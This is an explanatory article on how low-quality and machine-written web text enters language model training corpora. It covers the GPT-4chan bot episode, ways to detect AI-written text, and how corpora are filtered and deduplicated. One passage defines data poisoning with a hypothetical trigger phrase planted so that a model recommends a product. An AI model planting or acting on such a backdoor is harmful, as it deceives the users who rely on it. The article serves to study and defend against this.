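# Low-quality and harmful AI-generated text on the public web as a poison for language model training data

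## How web text becomes training data, and what poisoning it means

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in enormous collections of writing, most of it from the public web. Developers gather this writing with automated crawlers and remove what their filters catch, so spam, errors, abuse and propaganda have always been part of the mix. The web also holds a growing amount of synthetic text, which a language model wrote or substantially edited, though estimates of the amount depend on detectors that make mistakes. Many people fear that this text will damage the next models, but it is less clear that it would do more damage than the bad writing people had already put online, such as posts on antivaccine forums.

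### The GPT-4chan episode

In an early case, bots posted large amounts of machine-written abuse on a real website. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, presented a model called GPT-4chan. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, which means training it further on a narrower collection of text. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) provided that collection, 134.5 million posts from "Politically Incorrect", or /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories are common. Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone there.

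Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) gives the usual figures, which come from Kilcher himself: nine bots made about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of the board's traffic that day. The share is believable, since Papasavva and colleagues counted 112,300 posts on an average day and The Next Web put the figure at around 150,000. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, counts ten bots and, with a second 24-hour run, 30,000 posts in all. Users noticed the volume and opened threads to work out who was behind it, and some suspected a government. Blank posts gave the bots away. The bots were copying people who post a picture with no words, but they could not attach pictures.

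Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical imaging researcher in Adelaide, said that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, since Kilcher had neither informed the message board's users nor asked for their consent. Others objected to the public release of the model. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, prompted the demo four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds. Hugging Face, the site where Kilcher had posted the model, first restricted access and then blocked it. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022). Percy Liang of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, though he accepted that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text. Vee (2022), in *Automated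 Trolling*, counts 360 signatures by early July.

Kilcher called the project a prank. He told Vice that his bots were among the mildest posters on the board, and that he had limited their run and had not released the bot code. He also said his critics could not name one instance of harm. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, replied that this missed the point because the harm was foreseeable, whether or not anyone had documented it yet.

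Oddly, GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, and Kilcher said in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". The test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" every time would get full marks. Larger models generally did worse. Lin and colleagues favoured the explanation that a model which imitates the web more closely also imitates its mistakes more closely.

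On the multiple-choice version with a single right answer, GPT-4chan's gain only brought it level with random guessing. It scored 22.5%, and guessing earns 22.6%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). GPT-J and GPT-3 had done worse than guessing because the wrong options are things people often write. Andrey Kurenkov argued in The Gradient that the fine-tuning had most likely erased some misconceptions from the model and made its choices more random, and that training GPT-J on random strings would have raised the score even more. GPT-4chan also improved when it had to write its own answers, but that version counts irrelevant answers as truthful, and a model that imitates /pol/ may well produce many of them.

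Vee, who does not admire the release, credits Kilcher with a compelling point about the benchmark's validity, and later work has strengthened it. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that two test-taking tricks, eliminating options that imply one another and picking the odd one out, could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden, though their own implementation scored 66.6%. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could still tell right answers from wrong ones in that version 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using six surface features of the answers, chiefly the number of negations in each. These results don't prove that the models of 2022 used such tricks, but they do mean that a model can become plainly nastier while its score on a respected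 truthfulness benchmark rises, and that one score is weak evidence about what a batch of training text has done.

### A flood on one site, a trace in a corpus

For a day, the bots supplied a tenth of everything on /pol/. Their weight in a model's training data would be another matter. Models process text in tokens, units a little shorter on average than an English word, and the collection of text that a developer trains a model on is its corpus. Assume 50 tokens a post, and take 15 trillion tokens as an illustrative size for a large corpus:

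15,000 posts × 50 tokens = 750,000 tokens

750,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.000005%

That is one token in 20 million. The dose of a kind of bad text is its share of the training tokens (or its number of documents). This figure is based on every post reaching the corpus, but few would have. 4chan permanently deletes a thread seven days after archiving it, so a crawler that visits only occasionally will miss most threads.

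C4, an older corpus that Google made by filtering a web crawl from April 2019, gives an idea of how little 4chan text ends up in training data. The Washington Post (2023) ranked C4's 15 million websites by the number of tokens from each, and 4chan.org was number 4,339,889. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, reported that his own blog was number 106,649, with 189,767 tokens. C4 therefore contains less text from all of 4chan's boards together than from his blog. At 50 tokens a post, 4chan's total is fewer than 3,800 posts, which is under an hour of traffic on /pol/ alone. The true amount may be somewhat higher, because outside archives keep copies of some old threads, which would not be counted under 4chan's own address.

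GPT-4chan is the opposite extreme. On the same assumption, the archive Kilcher used comes to about 6.7 billion tokens, which would be 0.045% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. He trained GPT-J on it undiluted, after its initial training on the 402 billion tokens of more varied text recorded in EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. One pass through the archive was enough, according to Kilcher in *GPT-4chan*, the model's documentation page. A model trained last on nothing but /pol/ will write like /pol/, so GPT-4chan is poor evidence about the effect of small amounts in a large mixture. Other researchers have tested that effect directly by adding measured amounts of message-board text to pretraining data.

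The volume of harmful text alone is of little use in predicting its effect on a model. A large amount can still be a negligible share of the training data, while a tiny amount might have an effect if it concerns something the rest of the data doesn't cover, because no other text then counteracts its influence on the model's predictions.

### From web page to assistant

Text passes through six stages on its way from a website into a chatbot. Developers vary the order of the middle ones.

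1. In the crawl, automated programs follow links and save the pages they reach. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive, which takes snapshots of a sample of the web and never holds the whole of it.
2. Text extraction strips away the page's code, menus and advertisements and keeps what looks like the main text.
3. Filtering removes pages that seem worthless. Heuristic filters are hand-written rules about surface features such as length, repetition or punctuation, while quality classifiers are small trained models that score a page by its resemblance to text chosen as good.
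4. Deduplication removes exact and near copies, so that an advertisement pasted on a thousand sites counts once or a few times.
5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across everything that is left. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in the manner in which it begins.
6. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions, sample answers and ratings of its replies, and they add safety training to make it refuse dangerous requests.

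Two of these stages, deduplication and post-training, are directly relevant to machine-written text. Deduplication easily catches older spam, which tends to repeat itself. A language model can word the same message differently every time, so matching software may treat a thousand versions as separate documents. Post-training makes the damage harder to assess, because a fault that bad text caused in the base model may not show in the finished assistant, even if it is still there.

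### Poisoning and pollution

Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it, with the aim of changing what a model does, though people often call all bad training text "poison". Pollution is bad text that reaches a corpus without anyone intending to affect a model. Kilcher ran his bots to see how the people on /pol/ would react, so any of their posts that later turned up in a corpus were pollution. The same is true of text from members of an antivaccine forum who want to persuade other parents, or from a spammer who wants a better place in search results. If Kilcher had written 15,000 posts so that some future model would recommend a certain product whenever it encountered a certain phrase, that would have been poisoning, even if every post was courteous.

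Motives can be mixed, of course. A propaganda site may write for human readers and be pleased if chatbots pick it up as well.

Identical text has the same effect on training regardless of who put it there or why, but intent affects how to look for it. Pollution turns up wherever its writers had their own reasons to write, so a random sample of the corpus gives a fair idea of how much there is. An attacker, however, can choose the site, the wording and the number of copies to get past filters, and a random sample may contain none of that text.

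### Four properties that people run together

Complaints about "slop" or "toxic data" usually mix up four properties of a text: being machine-written, false, abusive, and badly written. A text can have any one of these without the others.

- A language model's accurate and polite explanation of why tides follow the moon is machine-written and nothing worse.
- A retired nurse's careful, well-punctuated essay on how vaccines cause autism is false. It is also fluent, human and kindly meant.
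- A human columnist who reports a politician's voting record correctly, in elegant prose, and then wishes the politician dead has written something abusive.
- "u need 2 bleed the brakes agian theres air in teh line" is badly written, and may be just what the owner of the bicycle needed to know.

Each property calls for a different detector. A blocklist of obscene words will pass the nurse's essay, and a rule about spelling will delete the brake advice. A perfect detector of machine-written text would remove the text about tides and keep everything else on the list. Fringe text, meaning text from communities that hold claims rejected by the relevant experts, is a useful comparison because much of it is false on one subject and otherwise unremarkable. It therefore helps to show how much harm falsehood does without the other three properties.

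GPT-4chan's posts had at least two of the properties, and often more. The human posts around them were otherwise much the same, and this was Kilcher's best argument. He invited critics to spend time on /pol/ and ask whether a bot writing in the same style changed anything.

### Worse than what?

Kilcher's argument was about readers, but it carries over to training. Developers train on a limited number of tokens, so a document that goes in generally keeps another one out. Write h(x) for the amount by which some fault in the finished model grows when document x is in the corpus. Most alarm about a bad document b concerns h(b) alone. What matters for a corpus of web text is

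h(b) − h(w)

where w is the ordinary web document that b displaces. If the difference is near zero, deleting b and taking the next page from the crawl achieves nothing, however repellent b may be. The difference can even be negative, when the next page would have been worse.

The typical web document comes from a site that few people have heard of, and it may well be an advertisement or contain mistakes. Wikipedia was the second-largest source in C4, but The Washington Post also found at least ten sites selling dumpsters high in the ranking, one of them at number 183. The Post's journalists explained on Storybench that the 1,000 largest domains held only 8% of the tokens.

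The choice of baseline therefore matters when interpreting experiments. A researcher who adds bad text to a carefully cleaned corpus measures the distance between the bad text and clean text, which may be much greater than the distance between the bad text and w. The larger figure is the relevant one for a developer who could fill the same space with textbooks. The value of h(b) also depends on what the corpus already contains, since the first page to make a false claim may have a larger effect than the ten-thousandth.

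The "fault" in that formula still needs a definition. When people say that bad text degrades a model, they can mean any of four things:

- lower general ability, so that the model predicts ordinary text less well or makes more mistakes in reasoning, reading and arithmetic;
- less diversity, so that its output keeps to a narrower range of wording and ideas and rare subjects drop out;
- false beliefs on particular subjects, so that it repeats a myth about vaccines, say, while its answers on everything else stay as good as before;
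- worse conduct, such as insulting people, deceiving them or helping with dangerous requests.

A single batch of text can push a model's behavior, skills and factual accuracy in different directions. GPT-4chan's output became dreadful while its TruthfulQA score rose. A model trained on many polite antivaccine essays might remain polite and good at arithmetic but give a parent bad advice about measles.

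## How much of the web is machine-written, and how well detectors can tell

The share of synthetic text in a new corpus depends first on how much of the web is synthetic. Estimates from 2026 range from 10% to 50%, and they differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Five counts

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of machine-written web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a website. They picked sites from every tier and pages at random from each site, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and weighted the results to match the whole snapshot. They counted a page as machine-written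 if a language model had written or edited its text.

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design, with 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites newly archived by the Internet Archive each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took at most one page from each site and tested only its longest paragraph. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English-language articles with a publication date. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole sites using 15 pages from each, and counted a site as machine-written only if most of its prose was.

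| Source | Machine-written share | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 23.6% | all pages with enough text, in any language | August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% | all English-language pages | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 35% | English-language pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | about 35% | new English-language websites | mid-2025 |
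| Graphite | 49.9% | new English-language articles | first quarter of 2026 |
| He and Govindan | 20.9% | English-language sites first archived in the period | January to July 2026 |

AI-generated text is unevenly spread across the web. In August 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, its share was 11.6% in the most central tier of sites, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central. The two lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. These two tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 32.8% on pages wholly in English and 17.0% on pages with no English.

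Longer pages were also more likely to be machine-written, at 30.2% of those with at least 300 words compared with 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. Because dose is a share of tokens, synthetic text could make up more of a corpus than the page count suggests. But detectors tend to catch long texts more easily, which may explain some of the difference, and a page that a model only edited still contains many of its author's own words.

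### Why the figures differ

Much of the web predates ChatGPT, so the share of pages that are machine-written depends on whether older pages are counted. From the same sample, Bestvater and colleagues got 10% with older pages included and 35% for newer pages alone. The 35% figure is less reliable because it depends on publication dates. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a publication date in their code, and those pages may well be unusual in other ways.

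Graphite included only articles and lists that had such a date and the hidden markup that identifies a page as an article. This favors pages that people publish to attract search traffic and leaves out home pages and most shops, so the figure is a poor guide to the web as a whole, though it may be a fair one for blog posts. It is also hard to separate human from machine writing because many articles now come from both, as Axios noted in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite classed an article as AI-written if at least half of it seemed to be AI-generated or AI-assisted, whereas Visokay's group included any page that a model had noticeably edited.

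The two also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite's share has stayed near half since early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. Part of the difference is expected, because if half of all new pages are machine-written and old pages gradually disappear, the share among all pages will keep rising towards half for years. But that rise should slow over time, so it doesn't explain the faster growth. Machine-written text may have spread to the kinds of page that Graphite leaves out, or site owners may be using models to rewrite their old pages. Neither group tested these explanations.

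The gap between Pew's and Visokay's figures is harder to explain. Both teams used the same free detector, Open Pangram, on the same archive, a month apart. Pew flagged 10% of English-language pages, but Visokay's group estimated 32.8% for pages wholly in English. One possible reason is that Pew reported the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay's group corrected for the detector's mistakes.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

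Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages it catches, and specificity is the share of human pages it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, the share q that the detector flags is made up of hits and false alarms:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

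Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% flags 12% of pages. Then

p = (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.48 = 20.8%

In a sample of 1,000 pages, that means 208 are machine-written, and the detector flags 104 of them. It also wrongly flags 16 of the 792 human-written pages, for a total of 120 flagged pages. This raw figure is too low because the detector misses many more pages than it wrongly flags. On pages from 2019, the raw figure would be too high, since nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

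The estimate depends heavily on the detector's assumed sensitivity and specificity. With a sensitivity of 70%, the same 12% implies a machine-written share of 14.7%. With the original sensitivity and a specificity of 96%, it implies 17.4%. Nobody can measure sensitivity directly on today's web, because nobody knows which pages are machine-written.

Visokay and colleagues built the same relation into a larger statistical model. They estimated the false-alarm rate from the 30 snapshots before 2022 and sensitivity from texts of known origin. They also let both rates shift once after 2021, because newer models write differently. The 15 versions of their model that allowed this shift and a trend over time put the machine-written share at between 22.3% and 24.2% for August 2026. Without the shift, the estimate was 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, the estimate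 fell to between 9% and 22%. A rise in flags can come from more machine-written text or more false alarms, and it is impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Their published margin of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes a single shift, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Detector errors alone probably don't explain Pew's low figure. Pew's setup flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have to miss about 72% of machine-written pages to report 10% when the true share was 32.8%. In Visokay's tests, Open Pangram missed 28% of such texts in a standard English collection, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different cut-offs. Pew also gave the detector all the text on a page, whereas Visokay's group first removed menus and other boilerplate and then dropped pages with little text left. Visokay's group estimates that without those steps the same detector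 would flag 13% to 19% of English-language pages. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained, although the group writes that the range "brackets" Pew's figure.

### What the new pages contain

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the spread of machine-written text has changed what the web contains. They turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared pages in pairs, on a scale where identical pages score 1. Pairs of pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted averaged 0.0701, and pairs of other pages averaged 0.0526. The first figure is 33% higher, but both are close to zero, so two machine-written pages picked at random still have little in common. The machine-written pages also scored much higher for positive tone, averaging 0.70 against 0.34.

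Some of this may be because commercial sites are more likely to use language models, and sales copy was cheerful and repetitive long before ChatGPT. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month's sample and the share of claims that fact-checkers refuted, but the sample was too small for this to be strong evidence that there is no link. They recruited 50 people and gave each of them five articles, with up to five claims per article. Some assignments overlapped, so this covers at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month.

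A sample this small can easily miss a real difference in accuracy. Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages are false, compared with 10% on machine-written pages. As the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. In a monthly sample of 38 claims, the expected number of false ones would rise from 1.9 to 2.6. Random variation would easily hide that increase, so the study's result is compatible with machine-written pages having twice the error rate of human-written ones.

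They found no significant loss of variety in style either, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed thought individual styles were disappearing. They measured variety by how much pages overlapped in three-character sequences, which seems a crude measure of what a reader would call style.

### How detectors work

The free detector Binoculars relies on predictability and needs no examples of machine-written text. It runs a passage through two closely related language models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and machine-written text usually has low perplexity because models tend to choose likely words. Perplexity alone is misleading, however, since an odd subject makes any text harder to predict. Binoculars therefore divides by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model finds the other's predictions at the same points in the text:

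score = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity of the two models

A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text, and one common cut-off is about 0.9. Famous passages also score low because the models have memorized them, so He and Govindan's system classed a website that hosts the Bible as machine-written.

The company Pangram instead trains classifiers on labelled examples. Its Open Pangram is a small language model further trained on human texts and on texts that models wrote or edited. It scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2. Such a classifier can learn any pattern that separates the two groups, including traces of light editing. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detected 94% of texts co-written by people and a model, while Binoculars detected 34%. Both detected about 72% of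 fully machine-written English texts.

Pangram's paid versions seem better than Open Pangram. Pew Research Center compared one of them with Open Pangram on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96%. That figure overstates their agreement because most pages are easy to class as human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61 out of 1. Visokay's group ran a newer paid version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as machine-written.

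They set the free detectors to flag 1% of human texts in their test collections. On real English-language pages from before 2022, where practically every flag was a false alarm, the rates were several times higher:

| English-only pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram: wrongly flagged | Binoculars: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com addresses | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov addresses | 3.4% | 4.7% |
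| .edu addresses | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

A single error rate therefore can't describe a whole corpus, and a detector that is safer for university pages may be worse for shop pages. Detection is even less reliable on very short texts. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer.

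Open Pangram is less reliable on text that isn't entirely in English. It wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that combined English with another language. Its false alarms clustered on the same sites, which suggests it was reacting to page templates. It caught only 36% of machine-written texts in languages other than English, while Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts. More than half of the non-English pages in the Visokay sample are in languages that none of the test collections covers, so the detector's accuracy on them is unknown.

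Newer models also get past the older methods. He and Govindan's system, which relies on Binoculars, caught nearly all the sites they generated in 2025 with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, they generated 67 more, and the system caught none. The median page's score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, well into the human range. The system also missed every site in small batches from GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in their test, half of them from the new Wix sites and half from 2014.

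Binoculars shows the same weakness on real pages, flagging only 8% to 13% of those that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. Visokay's estimate combines two detectors, but in practice it depends heavily on Open Pangram.

### Cleaning a corpus with a detector

A developer who wants to remove synthetic text has to judge every page, which is harder than estimating a total. Take 1,000 English-only pages from August 2026, with 328 machine-written ones among them. Assume that Open Pangram catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest. If the developer deletes everything it flags:

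- 236 of the 328 machine-written pages go, and 92 stay;
- 30 of the 672 human pages go, and 642 stay.

The filter reduces the machine-written share from 32.8% to 12.5%, but it also removes one in 22 human-written pages. That might be acceptable for English. In other languages, the filter would miss nearly two-thirds of the machine-written pages. On pages that mix English with another language, it would delete more than a quarter of the human-written ones, and on snapshots from 2019, almost everything it deleted would be human writing.

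Text from the newest models is the most likely to get past detectors, so an old detector can flag little of a corpus simply because the writing tools have improved. False alarms cluster by site, so some human-run websites would lose far more than one in 22 of their pages.

False alarms matter most when machine-written sites are rare. If 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, He and Govindan point out, about one in six flagged sites would be human-written. They reduce these errors by pooling several pages from the same site. In nine out of ten trials, judging a site on a single page wrongly flagged at most 0.70% of human sites and missed at most 15.2% of machine-written ones. With 15 pages, those figures fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The method works only for models that the underlying detector can recognize, and only for sites with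 enough prose. A label for a whole site can also be wrong for its older pages. Of 34,172 sites with dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 4,774 seemed to have moved towards machine-written text.

Pangram, a commercial detector that works on recent models, is also expensive. He and Govindan paid about $100 to run it on 1,320 pages. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to test, so checking them all at that price would cost about $120 million, compared with about $320,000 at the rate they paid for Binoculars. A large customer would surely negotiate a discount, but for now Pangram costs hundreds of times more than Binoculars, which doesn't work on recent models.

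### Cut-off dates

Anyone who wants text from before chatbots can use old snapshots of the web. A page in a 2021 snapshot was certainly online by then, but it could still be machine-written, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed and, as He and Govindan note, much of the web in less widely used languages is machine translation. Even so, the web had much less text from capable language models before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

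The date has to come from the snapshot, because most pages carry no publication date and publishers can falsify the dates on the rest. A website's age is also an unreliable guide to when its text was written. Of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches, 67.6% already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some had been abandoned and then reused. For example, HackySackGame.com was an empty placeholder in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries.

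Training only on pages from before late 2022 would also be wasteful. The model would know nothing about later events, and most of the text it missed would be human writing. Even among new websites from mid-2025, the detector that Dolezal and colleagues used found no sign of AI in about 65%. The older snapshots would still contain the spam, the abuse and the antivaccine posts.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognize it later. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the model leans slightly towards one of them, the "green" half. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with chance. For T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

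z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

About half the tokens in human writing should be green. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, that is 30 more than expected, giving a z-score of 30 / 7.07 = 4.2. A score that high would occur by chance in fewer than two of every 100,000 human passages. Unlike the error rates of Binoculars and Pangram, this false positive rate follows from the watermark's design, and a stricter threshold or a longer text can lower it further.

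A filter can recognize a watermark only if the model's maker added one and the filter has the key. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out, and rewriting the text with another model can erase it. Dolezal and colleagues describe text watermarks as easily circumvented. A spammer has a reason to remove one, while an ordinary user who asks a chatbot to tidy up a page probably won't bother. Watermarks might therefore help identify a fair amount of pollution but very little deliberate poisoning. They also can't help identify the unmarked text that is already online.

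### Scores for a whole corpus

A developer may not need a verdict on each page to decide whether a batch of text deserves a closer look. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for a whole collection. They measure three things that tend to change when models write the text: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. They then compare the results with a sample of text from before language models were common. If f is the list of three measurements, μ its average in the clean sample and Σ a table of how the measurements vary together there, the score is

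s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is a distance in units of normal variation. A collection with an unusual vocabulary scores high only if clean collections rarely vary that much. When two measurements usually rise and fall together, the formula avoids counting the same difference twice.

The evidence so far is slight. The main test used collections of 20 short documents, in which the "synthetic" part was repetitive templates the researchers wrote by hand. The score ranked these collections by how much template text they contained with a correlation of 0.930, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.969. The researchers also tried text from a model with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They did not test the score on output from leading models, whose text is the hardest to recognize.

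Myakala and colleagues also tested what happens after a cleanup. They put eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the highest-scoring parts step by step, and trained a small model on what remained. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other. Recall stayed at those levels until they had removed 60% of the collection. When they removed 75%, it fell to six and five, because they had begun to delete the documents that held the facts. The synthetic text had done no visible damage even before the cleanup. The researchers attribute this to a flaw in their design, as the model saw the few facts so often that it would have memorized them anyway. The experiment therefore can't show whether cleaning helps, but it does show that removing too much deletes good material.

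### Where a page came from and whether it is any good

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not measure its quality. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a single narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited everything to one made-up author. Removing them would probably not harm a corpus. But a detector that also flags edited text would flag a careful page about feeding by a rabbit breeder who had asked a chatbot to correct the English. Dolezal and colleagues make a similar point about people who write in a second language and about translations into languages with little text online. Some developers also generate synthetic text for training.

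A developer wants to know h(b) − h(w), the damage a page does compared with the page that would take its place. None of the detectors measures this, though machine authorship may be a clue to it, as an address on a free web host might be.

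## What ordinary filters remove from the crawl and what they let through

Long before chatbots existed, developers were discarding most of what crawlers collected. Their filters take much less compute to run than a detector of machine-written text, and nearly every web page in a large open corpus has passed through them, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### What the crawl held before chatbots

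In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected the text of every Common Crawl snapshot from before 2023. The pool held 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, nearly all of it older than ChatGPT. They discarded 98.4% of the text to make their training corpus, DCLM-Baseline, which holds 3.8 trillion tokens.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much of the crawl each stage removed. The team started with about 250 billion documents from 104 snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024.

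| Stage | Share of the original documents it removed | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | 0.9% | 99% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% | 59% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% | 37% |
| Internal repetition | 12.5% | 24% |
| Boilerplate lines | 2.8% | 21% |
| Not in English | 2.4% | 19% |
| Suspicious sentences | 3.7% | 15% |
| Exact copies | 10.2% | 5% |
| Near copies | 1.2% | 4% |
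| Selection by topic and quality | 2.6% | 1% |

About one document in 80 reached the model. The table counts each page only under the first test it failed, so it is a poor guide to how much of each kind of junk the web contained. For example, the earlier tests had probably caught most pages in other languages, so the language filter seems to have removed very little.

Exact duplicates were the biggest problem among the pages that passed the early tests, making up two-thirds of them. Of the pages that passed, 24% matched another page in the same snapshot and a further 43% matched one in a different snapshot, often because the crawler had revisited the same page. Most of the duplicates were not plagiarism or spam. Boilerplate was just as common. For *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus from the same institute, the developers removed roughly 70% of the paragraphs in their Common Crawl text because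 they recurred so often. French text shows a similar pattern. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) started with 5.8 trillion tokens of French text, which heuristic filters reduced to 3.5 trillion and near-duplicate removal then reduced to 0.8 trillion.

Spam and adult pages are harder to count. The 0.9% that the Olmo team's blocklist removed is a minimum, because a blocklist checks only addresses, and later rules about repetition and stock phrases caught more spam. None of the stages is designed to detect poor machine translation, but an English-only corpus avoids much of it by excluding the less widely used languages where, according to He and Govindan, it is most common.

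### One page through the filters

When a bicycle shop's web page explains how to bleed a hydraulic brake, extraction software first has to separate the explanation from the menu, shopping cart and cookie notice. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version of each page, but Li and colleagues found that using either of two dedicated extraction tools instead raised a model's average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points.

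The shop's address contains no word on the blocklist, so the page moves on to the heuristic rules. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, these rules check the page's length, its proportion of letters and digits, and how often it repeats itself. The pipeline also removes lines containing phrases such as "items in cart". A small model then estimates the probability that the text is English, and the page needs at least 0.65 to pass. Finally, the page fails if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least a fifth of them look suspicious, for instance because they have many capitalized words. A useful repair guide with many headings could fail this last check.

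The Olmo team spent only about $11,300 on this part of the pipeline, or less than five cents per million documents. Running the Binoculars detector on a million pages would cost about $200 at the rate He and Govindan paid.

Next comes the search for copies. Software can find exact duplicates by computing a short code, called a hash, from each page's text and looking for identical codes. Near copies need a measure of overlap. Split each page into every run of five consecutive tokens, and call the two sets of runs A and B. Their similarity is

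J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs the pages share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing billions of pages in pairs would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the lowest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number is J. The Olmo team used 26 groups of 11 such functions and treated two pages as possible copies if they matched on all 11 in at least one group. The probability of that is

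P = 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶

P is 99.99% for pages with a similarity of 0.9, 90% at 0.8, and only 1.3% at 0.5. The software then checks the actual similarity of the possible copies and keeps the most recently crawled page from each cluster. If another site had copied the shop's guide and the crawler visited that site later, the software would keep the copy and remove the original.

Removing duplicates does not select for quality. Earlier research had found that pages with more copies tended to be better, and the Olmo team gave up that signal so that they could later choose for themselves which pages to repeat.

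### How a quality classifier scores a page

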